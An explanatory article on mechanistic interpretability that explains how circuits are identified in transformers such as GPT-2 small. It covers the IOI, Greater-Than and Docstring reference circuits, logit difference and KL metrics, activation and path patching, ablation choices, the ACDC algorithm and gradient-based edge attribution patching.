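# How Circuits Are Identified in Neural Networks and Whether Their Importance Measures Can Be Compared

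## What is a circuit, and what does it mean for an attention head to belong to one?

A circuit is the part of a neural network that carries out one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. The term comes from mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research in which researchers try to work out, component by component, how a trained network computes its outputs. Most circuit research now concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Much of it uses GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter transformer that OpenAI released in 2019, because it is small enough for researchers to test every component.

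Methods for finding circuits score the importance of each component of the network, or of each connection between two components, and keep those that score high enough. Some methods disable a component and measure how much worse the network performs, some use gradients, some learn a mask that switches components on and off, and one counts discrete codes that represent a component's activity. Comparing their results takes some care, starting with what each method scores.

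### How a transformer becomes a graph

A transformer works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (768 numbers in GPT-2 small) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. The attention block contains several attention heads that run in parallel, and each head moves information from earlier token positions to the current one. The MLP block transforms the vector at each position separately. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, which makes 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. After the last layer, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

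Neither block overwrites the vector it receives. It computes an output and adds it on. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the update for layer *l* as follows, leaving out a normalisation step:

$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \text{attention}(x^{l})$$

$$x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{l,\text{mid}})$$

The running total is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that at any depth it is the original token vectors plus everything earlier blocks have added. They also showed that heads add their outputs independently. Standard code joins the results of all heads in a layer and multiplies them by one large matrix, but multiplying each head's result by its own piece of that matrix and summing the products gives the same answer.

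Because each component adds its output to the stream, a later component can read the output of any earlier one. Suppose a head in layer 2 adds the vector *a* to the stream and an MLP in layer 5 adds *b*. A head in layer 9 reads the stream through a matrix *W*, and *W*(*a* + *b*) = *Wa* + *Wb*. The layer-2 head therefore contributes its own term, *Wa*, to the layer-9 head's input, even with six layers in between. Elhage and colleagues multiply the output matrix of the earlier layer by the input matrix of the later one and call the product "virtual weights", which measure how much the later layer reads of what the earlier one wrote. The product can be close to zero, because a head uses only a small subspace of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, and two heads that use separate subspaces do not interact.

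Researchers can draw a transformer as a graph in which the nodes are components and edges carry each component's output to the input of every later component. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) defines a node's input as the sum of the outputs of all nodes with an edge into it. A head in the last layer of GPT-2 small has 144 incoming edges: 132 from earlier heads, 11 from MLPs and one from the token vectors. Counted this way, the whole model has 11,611 edges. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) uses a graph of the same model with 32,923 edges, because it splits each head's input into three parts. Two are for the query and key, which determine where the head attends, and the third is for the value, which determines what it copies.

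The graph depends on how finely the researcher divides the model. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) treats each head at each token position as a separate node. Other graphs use single neurons as nodes, and some recent ones use features, which are directions in the activations found by a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses an activation as a combination of a few of these features.

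A circuit is a subgraph of this computation graph that accounts for the model's behaviour on one task, though definitions differ in the details. Hanna and colleagues require a minimal subgraph that suffices for the task. *MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, defines a circuit as a set of nodes and edges, while Zhang and colleagues include only edges.

What it means for a head to belong to a circuit depends on whether the circuit is made of nodes or edges. In a circuit of nodes, a head belongs if it is on the list, and everything it adds to the residual stream counts. In a circuit of edges, a head belongs if at least one selected edge touches it. For example, a head in layer 5 of GPT-2 small, numbering the layers from 0, has 80 outgoing edges in the simpler graph, with 72 going to later heads, seven to MLPs and one to the output. A circuit of edges might keep only one of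 these, while a circuit of nodes keeps all 80, but a diagram of either would show the head in the same place. To compare the two kinds of circuit, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), the report on a competition between circuit-finding methods, counts including a node as including all of its outgoing edges.

### Three tasks and their reference circuits

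Researchers check a method for finding circuits by comparing its output with a reference circuit, which they treat as the correct answer. They often use the same three reference circuits, which analysts found by hand.

The most studied task is indirect object identification (IOI). The prompt is an unfinished sentence that names two people, one of them twice, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct next word is "Mary". A simple way to find it is to list the names so far, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output of GPT-2 small and found 26 attention heads, of seven kinds, that together roughly carry out this procedure.

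| Kind of head | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|
| Previous Token Heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate Token Heads | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction Heads | Give the same signal by another route, using what the Previous Token Heads wrote |
| S-Inhibition Heads (four) | Attend to the second "John" and turn the Name Mover Heads away from that name |
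| Name Mover Heads (three) | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover Heads (two) | Attend to names as the Name Mover Heads do, but push their logits down |
| Backup Name Mover Heads (eight) | Take over the copying when a researcher disables the Name Mover Heads |

An attention head can belong to this circuit without helping to produce the right answer. Wang and colleagues include the Negative Name Mover Heads, which make the right answer less likely, and the Backup Name Mover Heads, which do not normally carry the name to the output. They leave out MLPs because their experiments covered only attention heads.

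The Greater-Than task, from Hanna and colleagues, also uses GPT-2 small. The prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and any two-digit number above 32 is a sensible continuation. The MLPs do much of the computation in this task. Attention heads in layers 5 to 9 carry the start year to the end of the prompt, which an MLP cannot do because it processes each position separately. The MLPs in layers 8 to 11 then raise the probability of later years.

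Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak found the Docstring circuit in 2023, in a four-layer transformer that has attention heads and no MLPs. The task is to continue the documentation of a Python function, as in this made-up example:

```
def f(self, river, lamp, colour, price, width, owner):
    """quiet garden morning
    :param colour: window report
    :param price: summer engine
    :param
```

The next argument in the function's list is `width`, so that is the right answer.

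Each of these is a clean prompt, meaning a prompt that elicits the behaviour. Most methods also need a corrupted prompt, a matched version altered so that the behaviour or the answer changes. Components whose activity differs between the two are candidates for the circuit, which excludes components that do the same thing on both, such as recognising that the text is English. For IOI, Wang and colleagues use three unrelated names, so that Alice and Bob go to the store but Charlie hands over the milk, which leaves no single sensible answer. Hanna and colleagues change the start year to 01, so that almost any end year is acceptable. For Docstring, the corrupted prompts have random argument names.

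The choice of corruption is debatable. O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, use the terms "positive" and "negative" examples instead. Their negative examples for Greater-Than have the war end in an earlier century than it began ("from 2024 to 19"). They argue that a start year of 01 probably leaves the circuit running, because the model still has to find a number above 01. In their experiments, the impossible dates gave better results than the 01 prompts.

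Conmy and colleagues rewrote all three published circuits as lists of edges, which made it possible to score a method edge by edge:

| Task | Edges in the whole model | Edges in the reference circuit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 32,923 | 1,041 | 3.2% |
| Greater-Than | 32,923 | 262 | 0.8% |
| Docstring | 1,377 | 37 | 2.7% |

The rewriting took some judgement. For example, in the IOI circuit, they connected every head of one kind to every head of another wherever the original diagram links the two kinds, and they added connections to the MLPs. They warn that the result is not a fully reliable ground truth.

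### Putting a number on the behaviour

Researchers also need a task metric, a number for how well the model, or some altered version of it, performs the behaviour.

Logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. If "Mary" has a logit of 15 and "John" a logit of 12, the difference is 3. Probabilities are proportional to the exponential of the logits, so "Mary" is then about 20 times as likely as "John". Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small over 100,000 IOI prompts, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Conmy and colleagues give a much lower average, 0.48, for the Docstring model.

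The Greater-Than task has many right answers, so Hanna and colleagues use the probability difference, which is the total probability of all years after the start year minus the total probability of the other years. A model that puts 0.85 on later years and 0.05 on the other years scores 0.80. Scores range from −1 to 1, and GPT-2 small scores 0.817.

KL divergence needs no right answer at all. It measures how far one probability distribution *Q* lies from another, *P*:

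$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

KL divergence measures how far the circuit's prediction, when it runs on its own, is from the full model's. It is 0 when the two predictions are identical and positive otherwise. If the full model gives "Mary" 0.8 and "John" 0.2, and the circuit gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09. Conmy and colleagues found a divergence of 0.44 for the IOI reference circuit and 0.078 for the Greater-Than one. A circuit that is more confident in the right answer than the full model scores better on logit difference but worse on KL divergence, so choosing a metric involves assuming something about what the circuit is for.

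### From scores to a verdict

Given a graph, a set of prompts and (for most methods) a metric, the methods follow much the same process. Arad and colleagues divide it into two stages, scoring all the parts of the graph and then selecting some of them. Entrants in their competition could submit either importance scores or yes-or-no decisions for each node and edge. When entrants submitted scores, the organisers made the decisions by keeping the highest-scoring parts at nine sizes between 0.1% and 50% of the model.

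Whether a head counts as part of a circuit depends on the threshold as well as on the score. ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, goes through the edges one at a time and removes an edge if doing so raises the KL divergence by less than a threshold. On IOI, with the threshold at 0.0575, it returned a circuit with nine heads. All nine are in the reference circuit, but that circuit has 26 heads, so ACDC missed 17. With the threshold lowered to 0.00398, it kept 443 edges, and the circuit included the Negative Name Mover Heads along with some heads that Wang and colleagues had not listed.

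In a made-up example with five heads, A, B and D belong to the reference circuit, and C and E do not. A method scores them A 0.9, B 0.7, C 0.5, D 0.4 and E 0.1. A true positive is a member of the circuit that the method keeps, and a false positive is a non-member that it keeps.

| Threshold | Heads kept | True positives | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | A | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| 0.60 | A, B | 2 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
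| 0.45 | A, B, C | 2 of 3 | 1 of 2 |
| 0.30 | A, B, C, D | 3 of 3 | 1 of 2 |
| 0.05 | all five | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 |

No threshold gets everything right, because C, a non-member, outscores D, a member. Plotting the share of true positives against the share of false positives for every threshold gives the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. The area under it, the AUC, equals the chance that a random member scores above a random non-member. There are six such pairs here, and the member scores higher in all but D against C, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Perfect ranking gives 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average. Tan and Maynard (2026) use this measure in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* and report a median AUC of 0.950 on edges for one of the methods they tried.

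The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling or squaring every score doesn't change it. This makes it useful for comparing methods whose scores have different units, but two methods with the same AUC can still select different heads. Suppose a second method swaps the scores of B and D. Its AUC is again 5/6, but at a threshold of 0.6 it selects A and D, whereas the first method selected A and B.

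An AUC for nodes is also hard to compare with an AUC for edges, because there are far more edges than nodes. There are 118 heads outside the IOI circuit, so a false-positive rate of 1% means about one wrong head. In the edge version of the same circuit, 31,882 edges are outside, so the same rate means about 319 wrong edges, nearly a third as many as the circuit contains.

O'Neill and Bui nonetheless use AUC to compare their method with ACDC, on both nodes and edges. Their method reduces each head's output to a code and looks for codes, or pairs of codes in two heads, that appear only on the clean prompts, without disabling any part of the model. They acknowledge that the two methods measure importance in fundamentally different ways, but defend the comparison by arguing that both produce the same kind of result, a yes or no for each head.

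That defence depends on whether different scores mean the same thing, so that removing a head with many distinctive codes would also damage the behaviour. It also depends on whether results for nodes can be compared with results for edges. In ACDC, an edge is a connection that the method can cut. The edge-level version of O'Neill and Bui's method counts pairs of codes that occur together in two heads, whether or not anything passes from one head to the other, and then converts the counts into a score for each head.

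## How does ablating an activation show whether a head or a connection matters?

ACDC and most other circuit-finding methods depend on the same experiment. While the model processes a prompt, a researcher replaces one activation (the vector that a component outputs) and measures how much the model's answer changes. This replacement is called ablation. A large change is evidence that the component matters for the behaviour, but a small change is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because another component may do the same job.

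### Activation patching, run by run

Activation patching is ablation with a value from another prompt. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe it as three forward passes, where a forward pass is one complete computation from prompt to output. To test one head on the IOI task, a researcher would:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, save every activation and record the task metric.
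2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save every activation again.
3. Run the clean prompt a second time, but overwrite the chosen head's output with its saved corrupted value. The later layers compute as usual from the altered residual stream, and the researcher records the metric again.

The first two runs are the same for every head, so testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on one pair of prompts takes 146 forward passes.

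The change in the metric is the head's indirect effect. With *m* for the metric and *a* for the head's activation, the definition in *MIB* amounts to:

$$\text{IE}(a) = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(a = a_{\text{corrupted}})\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

The "do" means the researcher sets the activation directly. If the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt and 1.8 after the patch, the indirect effect is −1.2. A head that lowers the logit difference has a positive indirect effect, because the patch removes that reduction.

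The term "indirect effect" comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics. A drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which affects the disease too. The effect through the aspirin is the indirect effect. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied the idea to language models, with neurons and attention heads as the intermediate step. They measured gender bias as the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". The ratio was 0.14 after "The nurse said that" and 13.1 after "The man said that". To find a head's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt, gave the head the activation it has on "man", and measured how much the ratio changed. To find the direct effect, they changed "nurse" to "man" in the prompt but kept the head's activation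 from "nurse".

Patching also works in the opposite direction, with a clean activation in a corrupted run. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, do this and divide the gain in logit difference (LD) by the whole gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

$$\frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

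Suppose the corrupted prompt has Mary giving the drink, so that "John" becomes the right answer and the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" falls from 3 to −3. If patching one head raises the difference to 0, the patch closes half of the gap and the head scores 0.5.

A head's activation patching score depends on the pair of prompts as well as on the head, because the choice of corrupted prompt determines which components patching finds. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the components that handle the landmark. Patching from the same sentence in Italian finds those that handle the language, and may miss the landmark components completely.

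### What to put in place of the activation

Researchers can also replace an activation with zeros, an average or a trained constant. In a made-up example, a head outputs 11 when the right answer is "Mary" and 9 when it is "John". A later component subtracts 10, which leaves a logit difference between "Mary" and "John" of +1 or −1. On a "Mary" prompt, zero ablation changes the logit difference from +1 to −10, so the model becomes almost certain of "John", although the head's output only ever produced a mild preference. Mean ablation replaces the output with 10, which leaves no preference. Resampling from a random prompt changes nothing half the time and gives the model a mild preference for "John" the other half.

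| Ablation | Replacement | What it removes | Artefact it can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | The whole output, including the part that is the same on every prompt | Later components may rely on the constant part and receive an input unlike any in training |
| Mean | The average over a reference set of prompts | Whatever varies across the set | The average may be unlike any real activation |
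| Resampling | The activation on another prompt | Whatever differs between the two prompts | Information about the other prompt, which may conflict with the rest of the network |
| Optimal | The constant that does least damage on the task | Everything specific to the prompt | The best constant may still carry some misleading information |

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its mean over a reference set and the deviation from that mean:

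$$h(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

Zero ablation removes both μ and δ, while mean ablation removes only δ. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results on IOI, perhaps because later components use μ as a built-in offset. They used mean ablation instead, which makes the choice of reference set important. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so an average over IOI prompts would still carry the signal that some name is a repeat. To remove that signal, they averaged over prompts with three unrelated names. They also took a separate average for each sentence template to keep the grammar of the original.

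Zero ablation is still used. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses it for its main experiments, though it calls zero an arbitrary value and repeats the tests with mean ablation. In *Thinking Sparks!*, mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another, which is a reason to prefer zero ablation even though it is cruder. The paper treats a large effect from zero ablation as evidence only that the model needs something in the head's output.

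Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can hurt performance. Deletion removes information that the component carried about the prompt, and this is the effect the researcher wants to measure. Spoofing inserts false information, which makes the network treat the prompt as a different one or puts the network in a state that never occurred in training. In the example above, all of the false confidence in "John" after zero ablation comes from spoofing.

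Their remedy, optimal ablation, replaces the activation with the constant *a*\* that keeps the ablated model's predictions as close as possible to the full model's, on average over the task:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x \mid \text{do}(A = a)),\, M(x)\big)$$

Here *M* is the model, *A* is the component and 𝓛 is the loss, which measures the gap between the two predictions. No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can do less damage than the optimal constant. Zero and mean ablation each use one constant. Resampling from a random prompt uses many, so its expected loss is an average over constants and cannot be lower than the loss from the optimal one. Li and Janson conclude that any damage beyond that minimum is spoofing.

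On IOI, Li and Janson found that spoofing accounts for most of what the older methods measure. For the median head or MLP, the loss from optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation, 17.7% of the loss from random resampling and 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation. It was 88.9% of the loss from patching with a matched corrupted prompt, which they call counterfactual ablation, though many papers also call it resampling. A matched prompt shares most of its words with the original, so the replacement activation rarely conflicts with the rest of the network but can leave some useful information in place. Researchers also have to design matching prompts for every task.

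The choice of ablation method also changes which components look most important. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking of heads and MLPs with the ranking from matched prompts. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. But optimal ablation is impractical for a method like ACDC, which tests thousands of candidate circuits. The best constants depend on which other parts of the network are ablated, so ACDC would have to retrain them for each candidate.

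An artefact of how a prompt is corrupted can even reverse the sign of a result. Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random (Gaussian) noise to the vectors of its key words. When Zhang and Nanda did this on IOI, one first-layer head appeared to hurt performance, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps. The noise had largely destroyed the head's usual attention pattern. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the names instead, the anomaly disappeared.

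### Noising and denoising

Noising puts a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the component is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising puts a clean activation into a corrupted run to test whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests often give different results, and they use logic gates to explain why.

Suppose components A and B feed C, and only C feeds the output. C needs both A and B to work in an AND circuit, but only one of them in an OR circuit.

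| Circuit | Patch | On A | On B | On C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | Noising | Breaks the behaviour | Breaks the behaviour | Breaks the behaviour |
| C = A AND B | Denoising | No effect | No effect | Restores the behaviour |
| C = A OR B | Noising | No effect | No effect | Breaks the behaviour |
| C = A OR B | Denoising | Restores the behaviour | Restores the behaviour | Restores the behaviour |

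Noising finds all three components of the AND circuit but only C in the OR circuit, and denoising does the reverse. In a transformer, components form AND circuits when they work in series, as when a head depends on an earlier one, and OR circuits when they work in parallel, as the backup heads in IOI do. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that ablating one head at a time ranks those backup heads poorly, whether the replacement activation is zero, mean, resampled or Gaussian.

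Heimersheim and Nanda also imagine a small circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer reads both words and raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random words. Noising the head, the neuron or either word's vector breaks the behaviour. Only denoising the neuron restores it, because denoising the head brings back "Nobel" without "Peace". The neuron's clean activation already includes what the earlier parts computed, so denoising it makes those parts look unnecessary.

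Denoising can therefore pick out a single layer of a long circuit. Noising is better for tracing the whole circuit, if there are no parallel routes.

Neither test shows that a component is *the* mechanism for a behaviour, though researchers often describe their results that way. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that a patching experiment shows only that changing certain components is enough to shift the output on average. Other components might shift it just as well. Strict necessity is a claim about a particular prompt, that the model's answer to it would have been different without the component. The paper recommends testing in both directions, as Heimersheim and Nanda do, as a practical step towards bringing the evidence closer to what researchers claim.

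### Ablating a head, a connection or a path

So far, each ablation has replaced a component's whole output, and every later component has received the replacement. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, warn that this disturbs many routes at once and can have unintended side effects. Ablating an edge is more precise, because it changes what one receiver gets and leaves the other receivers alone. Since a node's input is a sum, the researcher only has to swap one term. To ablate the edge from *u* to *v*, where *x* is the clean prompt and *x′* the corrupted one, the input of *v* becomes:

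$$\text{input}_v = u(x') + \sum_{w \neq u} w(x)$$

Suppose a head adds 5 to the residual stream on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted prompt, and the token vectors add 2 on both. Two later components, P and Q, both read the total, which is 7 on the clean prompt. Ablating the head replaces its 5 with 1, so P and Q both receive 3. Ablating only the head's edge to P changes P's input to 3 but leaves Q's at 7. If Q also reads P's output, Q's input may still change, because P now computes something different. Ablating a node is the same as ablating all of its outgoing edges together.

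Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, an early version of this idea, to build the IOI circuit. It measures how much a sender head affects a receiver without going through other heads, and takes four forward passes:

1. Run the corrupted prompt and save the activations.
2. Run the clean prompt and save the activations.
3. Run the clean prompt with the sender at its corrupted value and all other heads frozen at their clean values. Save the input that the receiver would get.
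4. Run the clean prompt normally, except that the receiver gets the saved input, and measure the metric.

Freezing the other heads in the third pass blocks every route through them. The MLPs are not frozen, so a signal that goes from the sender through an MLP to the receiver still counts as direct. In ACDC, that signal would not count as direct, because each MLP is a separate node.

Wang and colleagues first made the output the receiver. They found three heads, the Name Mover Heads, whose corruption sharply lowered the logit difference, and two whose corruption raised it. They then made the queries of the Name Mover Heads the receiver, found the four S-Inhibition Heads, and kept working backwards. Patching whole heads reveals less of the circuit. When Zhang and Nanda used it on the same task, swapping names to corrupt the prompts and measuring logit difference, they detected only one of the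 three Name Mover Heads. They concluded that a full account of the circuit needed both path patching and close manual inspection.

Path patching also distinguishes arrangements that look the same when a researcher patches whole heads. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a component A that affects the output and a component B that reads A. All of A's influence might pass through B, or A might affect the output directly while B only boosts or dampens the signal. Corrupting the direct path from A to the output changes the answer only in the second arrangement.

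Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extend the method to any set of paths from input to output. They rewrite the network so that each path has its own copy of the input. A network with two layers, *f*₀ and *f*₁, has four paths:

$$G(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

When all four places hold the same prompt, this is the original network. To test whether the path through both layers matters, the researcher changes only the prompt in *x*₃. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this method in a two-layer model to check a standard account of induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence. The paths in that account explained 28.2% of the heads' effect on the model's predictions. Adding paths through first-layer heads that attend to their own position raised the figure to 48.6%.

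Ablating paths is the most exact of the three kinds of ablation, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. Miller and colleagues left it out of their experiments and note that it is often impractical. The number of edges grows much more slowly, so researchers can test every edge in a model the size of GPT-2 small.

### The ACDC algorithm

Conmy and colleagues designed ACDC to automate the backward search that analysts had been doing by hand. It works on edges and in the noising direction:

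1. Take the whole graph as the starting circuit, and save all activations on the corrupted prompts.
2. Sort the nodes in reverse topological order, so that the output comes first and each node comes before the nodes that feed it.
3. Take the first node and one of its incoming edges. Replace what the edge carries with its corrupted value, run the clean prompts, and compute the KL divergence from the full model's predictions.
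4. If the divergence rises by less than the threshold τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise, restore it.
5. Do the same for the node's other incoming edges, and then for each remaining node.

With *G* for the full model, *H* for the current circuit and *H*′ for the circuit without the edge, ACDC removes the edge if:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \parallel H') - D_{\text{KL}}(G \parallel H) < \tau$$

A removed edge keeps its corrupted value in all later tests, so an edge's score depends on which edges have already been removed. If a node has lost all its outgoing edges, its inputs can't affect the output, so ACDC removes its incoming edges too.

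Conmy and colleagues also tried other metrics in place of KL divergence. In an early version that maximised the logit difference on IOI, the circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 within one run, while the full model's was about 3.55. KL divergence penalises a circuit for overshooting the full model's logit difference as well as for falling short of it.

A small made-up graph illustrates the algorithm. Its four nodes are heads A and B, an MLP called M, and the output Y. Both heads output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. M is an OR gate that outputs 1 if it receives a 1 from either head, and 0 otherwise. There are only two possible answers, and the logit difference between them is 2M + 0.9A + 0.1B, which is 3 on the clean prompt. The algorithm's threshold is 0.01.

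| Edge tested | Logit difference without it | KL divergence | Rise | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M → Y | 1.0 | 0.1698 | 0.1698 | Keep |
| B → Y | 2.9 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | Remove |
| A → Y | 2.0 | 0.0309 | 0.0307 | Keep |
| B → M | 2.9 | 0.0002 | 0 | Remove |
| A → M | 0.9 | 0.1930 | 0.1927 | Keep |

In the third row, the logit difference is 2.0 because B → Y is already gone. In the fourth row, removing B → M has no effect because A still switches M on. By the fifth row, A is M's only working input, so A → M has become essential.

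The final circuit is M → Y, A → Y and A → M. It doesn't include head B, although B drives M exactly as well as A does. If ACDC had tested A → M before B → M, it would have removed A's edge and kept B's, so B would be in the circuit. With a threshold of 0.05, ACDC would also have removed A → Y.

Conmy and colleagues ran a similar test on a one-layer transformer with an OR gate built in, and ACDC found only one of the two inputs. The order also mattered in a real model. ACDC normally tries the heads in a layer from the highest number to the lowest, but the opposite order gave better results on an induction task in a two-layer transformer. More generally, Bayat Makou and colleagues explain that when several edges are redundant, a greedy algorithm has to keep some and drop others, and small differences in the prompts can affect which ones it keeps.

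The replacement value also affects the circuit ACDC finds. On the Docstring task, with logit difference as the metric and the same threshold, ACDC kept 98 edges when it used corrupted activations and 177 when it used zeros. The larger circuit's predictions were also much further from the full model's.

The best-known result in the 2023 paper is on the Greater-Than task. With a threshold of 0.01585 and probability difference as the metric instead of KL divergence, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small. All 68 were in the circuit that Hanna and colleagues had found by hand with path patching, and they included every type of component in that circuit. At this threshold, ACDC therefore avoided false positives on this task but missed about three quarters of the manual circuit's 262 edges.

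ACDC was slow from the start because it tests each edge separately. The IOI run that found nine heads took eight minutes on an Nvidia A100, using a simpler graph that did not split heads into query, key and value. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours. In the course notes *Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2024), Atkinson and Prakash called the algorithm intractable for larger models. Atkinson thought its lasting value was the idea that researchers could automate the search and check the results against known circuits. Researchers still use ACDC, however. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a review from November, describes it step by step, and Bayat Makou and colleagues used it to extract 75 circuits from models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, about 12 times the size of GPT-2 small.

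## How do gradients and learned masks replace ablating components one at a time?

Ablating edges one at a time soon becomes too slow because each edge takes its own forward pass to test. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. (Conmy and colleagues count 432 more because they include three links inside each of the 144 heads.) *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) counts 3.9 million in CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model for writing code.

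Two main kinds of methods avoid ablating components one at a time. Attribution methods use gradients to estimate the effect of each ablation without performing it. Mask-based methods attach an adjustable switch to every component or edge and train all the switches together.

### Estimating an ablation from a gradient

A gradient here measures how fast the task metric changes as an activation moves slightly from its current value. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training neural networks, computes this gradient for every activation in one backward pass from output to input. Multiplying an activation's gradient by the difference between a replacement value and its current value estimates how much the replacement would change the metric.

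An early version is the head importance score for pruning (HISP), which Michel, Levy and Neubig used in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) to find heads that a model could do without. They multiply the output of each head, *h*, by a number ξ that is normally 1, and take the average size of the loss's slope with respect to ξ:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right| = \mathbb{E}_x\left|h(x)^\top \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial h(x)}\right|$$

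Lowering ξ from 1 to 0 is zero ablation, so HISP is a linear estimate of zero ablation's effect. HISP takes an absolute value, so a head that hurts performance can score as high as one that helps.

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates the effect of patching in a corrupted activation instead. For a node *n*, a clean prompt *x*, a corrupted prompt *x′* and a metric *m*, the score is:

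$$\hat{c}(n) = \big(n(x') - n(x)\big)^\top \frac{\partial m(x)}{\partial n(x)}$$

The gradient-based estimate is a first-order Taylor approximation, which treats the metric as linear between the clean and corrupted activations. Researchers then average the estimate over many pairs of prompts.

Suppose a head outputs the vector (3, −1) on the clean prompt and (1, 1) on the corrupted one, and the logit difference has slopes of 0.5 and 0.2 with respect to the two numbers. With the logit difference in place of the loss, HISP gives |3 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2| = 1.3. Attribution patching gives −2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.2 = −0.6, an estimate that patching the head would lower the logit difference by 0.6. The scores use the same gradient but differ because they estimate different ablations.

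Attribution patching takes two forward passes, one on each prompt, and one backward pass from the clean run. It needs the same number of passes whether it covers one node or every node in the model.

### From nodes to edges

Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same estimate to connections. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced it as a way to find circuits. The score of the edge from *u* to *v* is:

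$$\big(z'_u - z_u\big)^\top \nabla_v m$$

Here *z* and *z′* are the clean and corrupted outputs of *u*, and ∇ᵥ*m* is the gradient of the metric with respect to the input of *v*. GPT-2 small has 157 possible senders and 445 possible receiving inputs, counting each head's query, key and value separately. Once the three passes have produced a vector for each, multiplying pairs of these vectors gives the scores for all 32,491 edges.

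A node's attribution score is the sum of the signed scores of its outgoing edges. Syed and colleagues, however, rank edges by absolute value, and absolute values don't sum to the node's score in general. If a head has two outgoing edges that score +2 and −2, both edges are important, but the head's score is 0.

The same scores can produce different circuits, depending on how edges are selected. Syed and colleagues keep the *k* edges with the highest absolute scores. The resulting set can include dead ends, such as an edge out of a head that has no incoming edges in the circuit. Hanna and colleagues use a greedy search that starts at the output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into the circuit so far, so every chosen edge has a route to the output.

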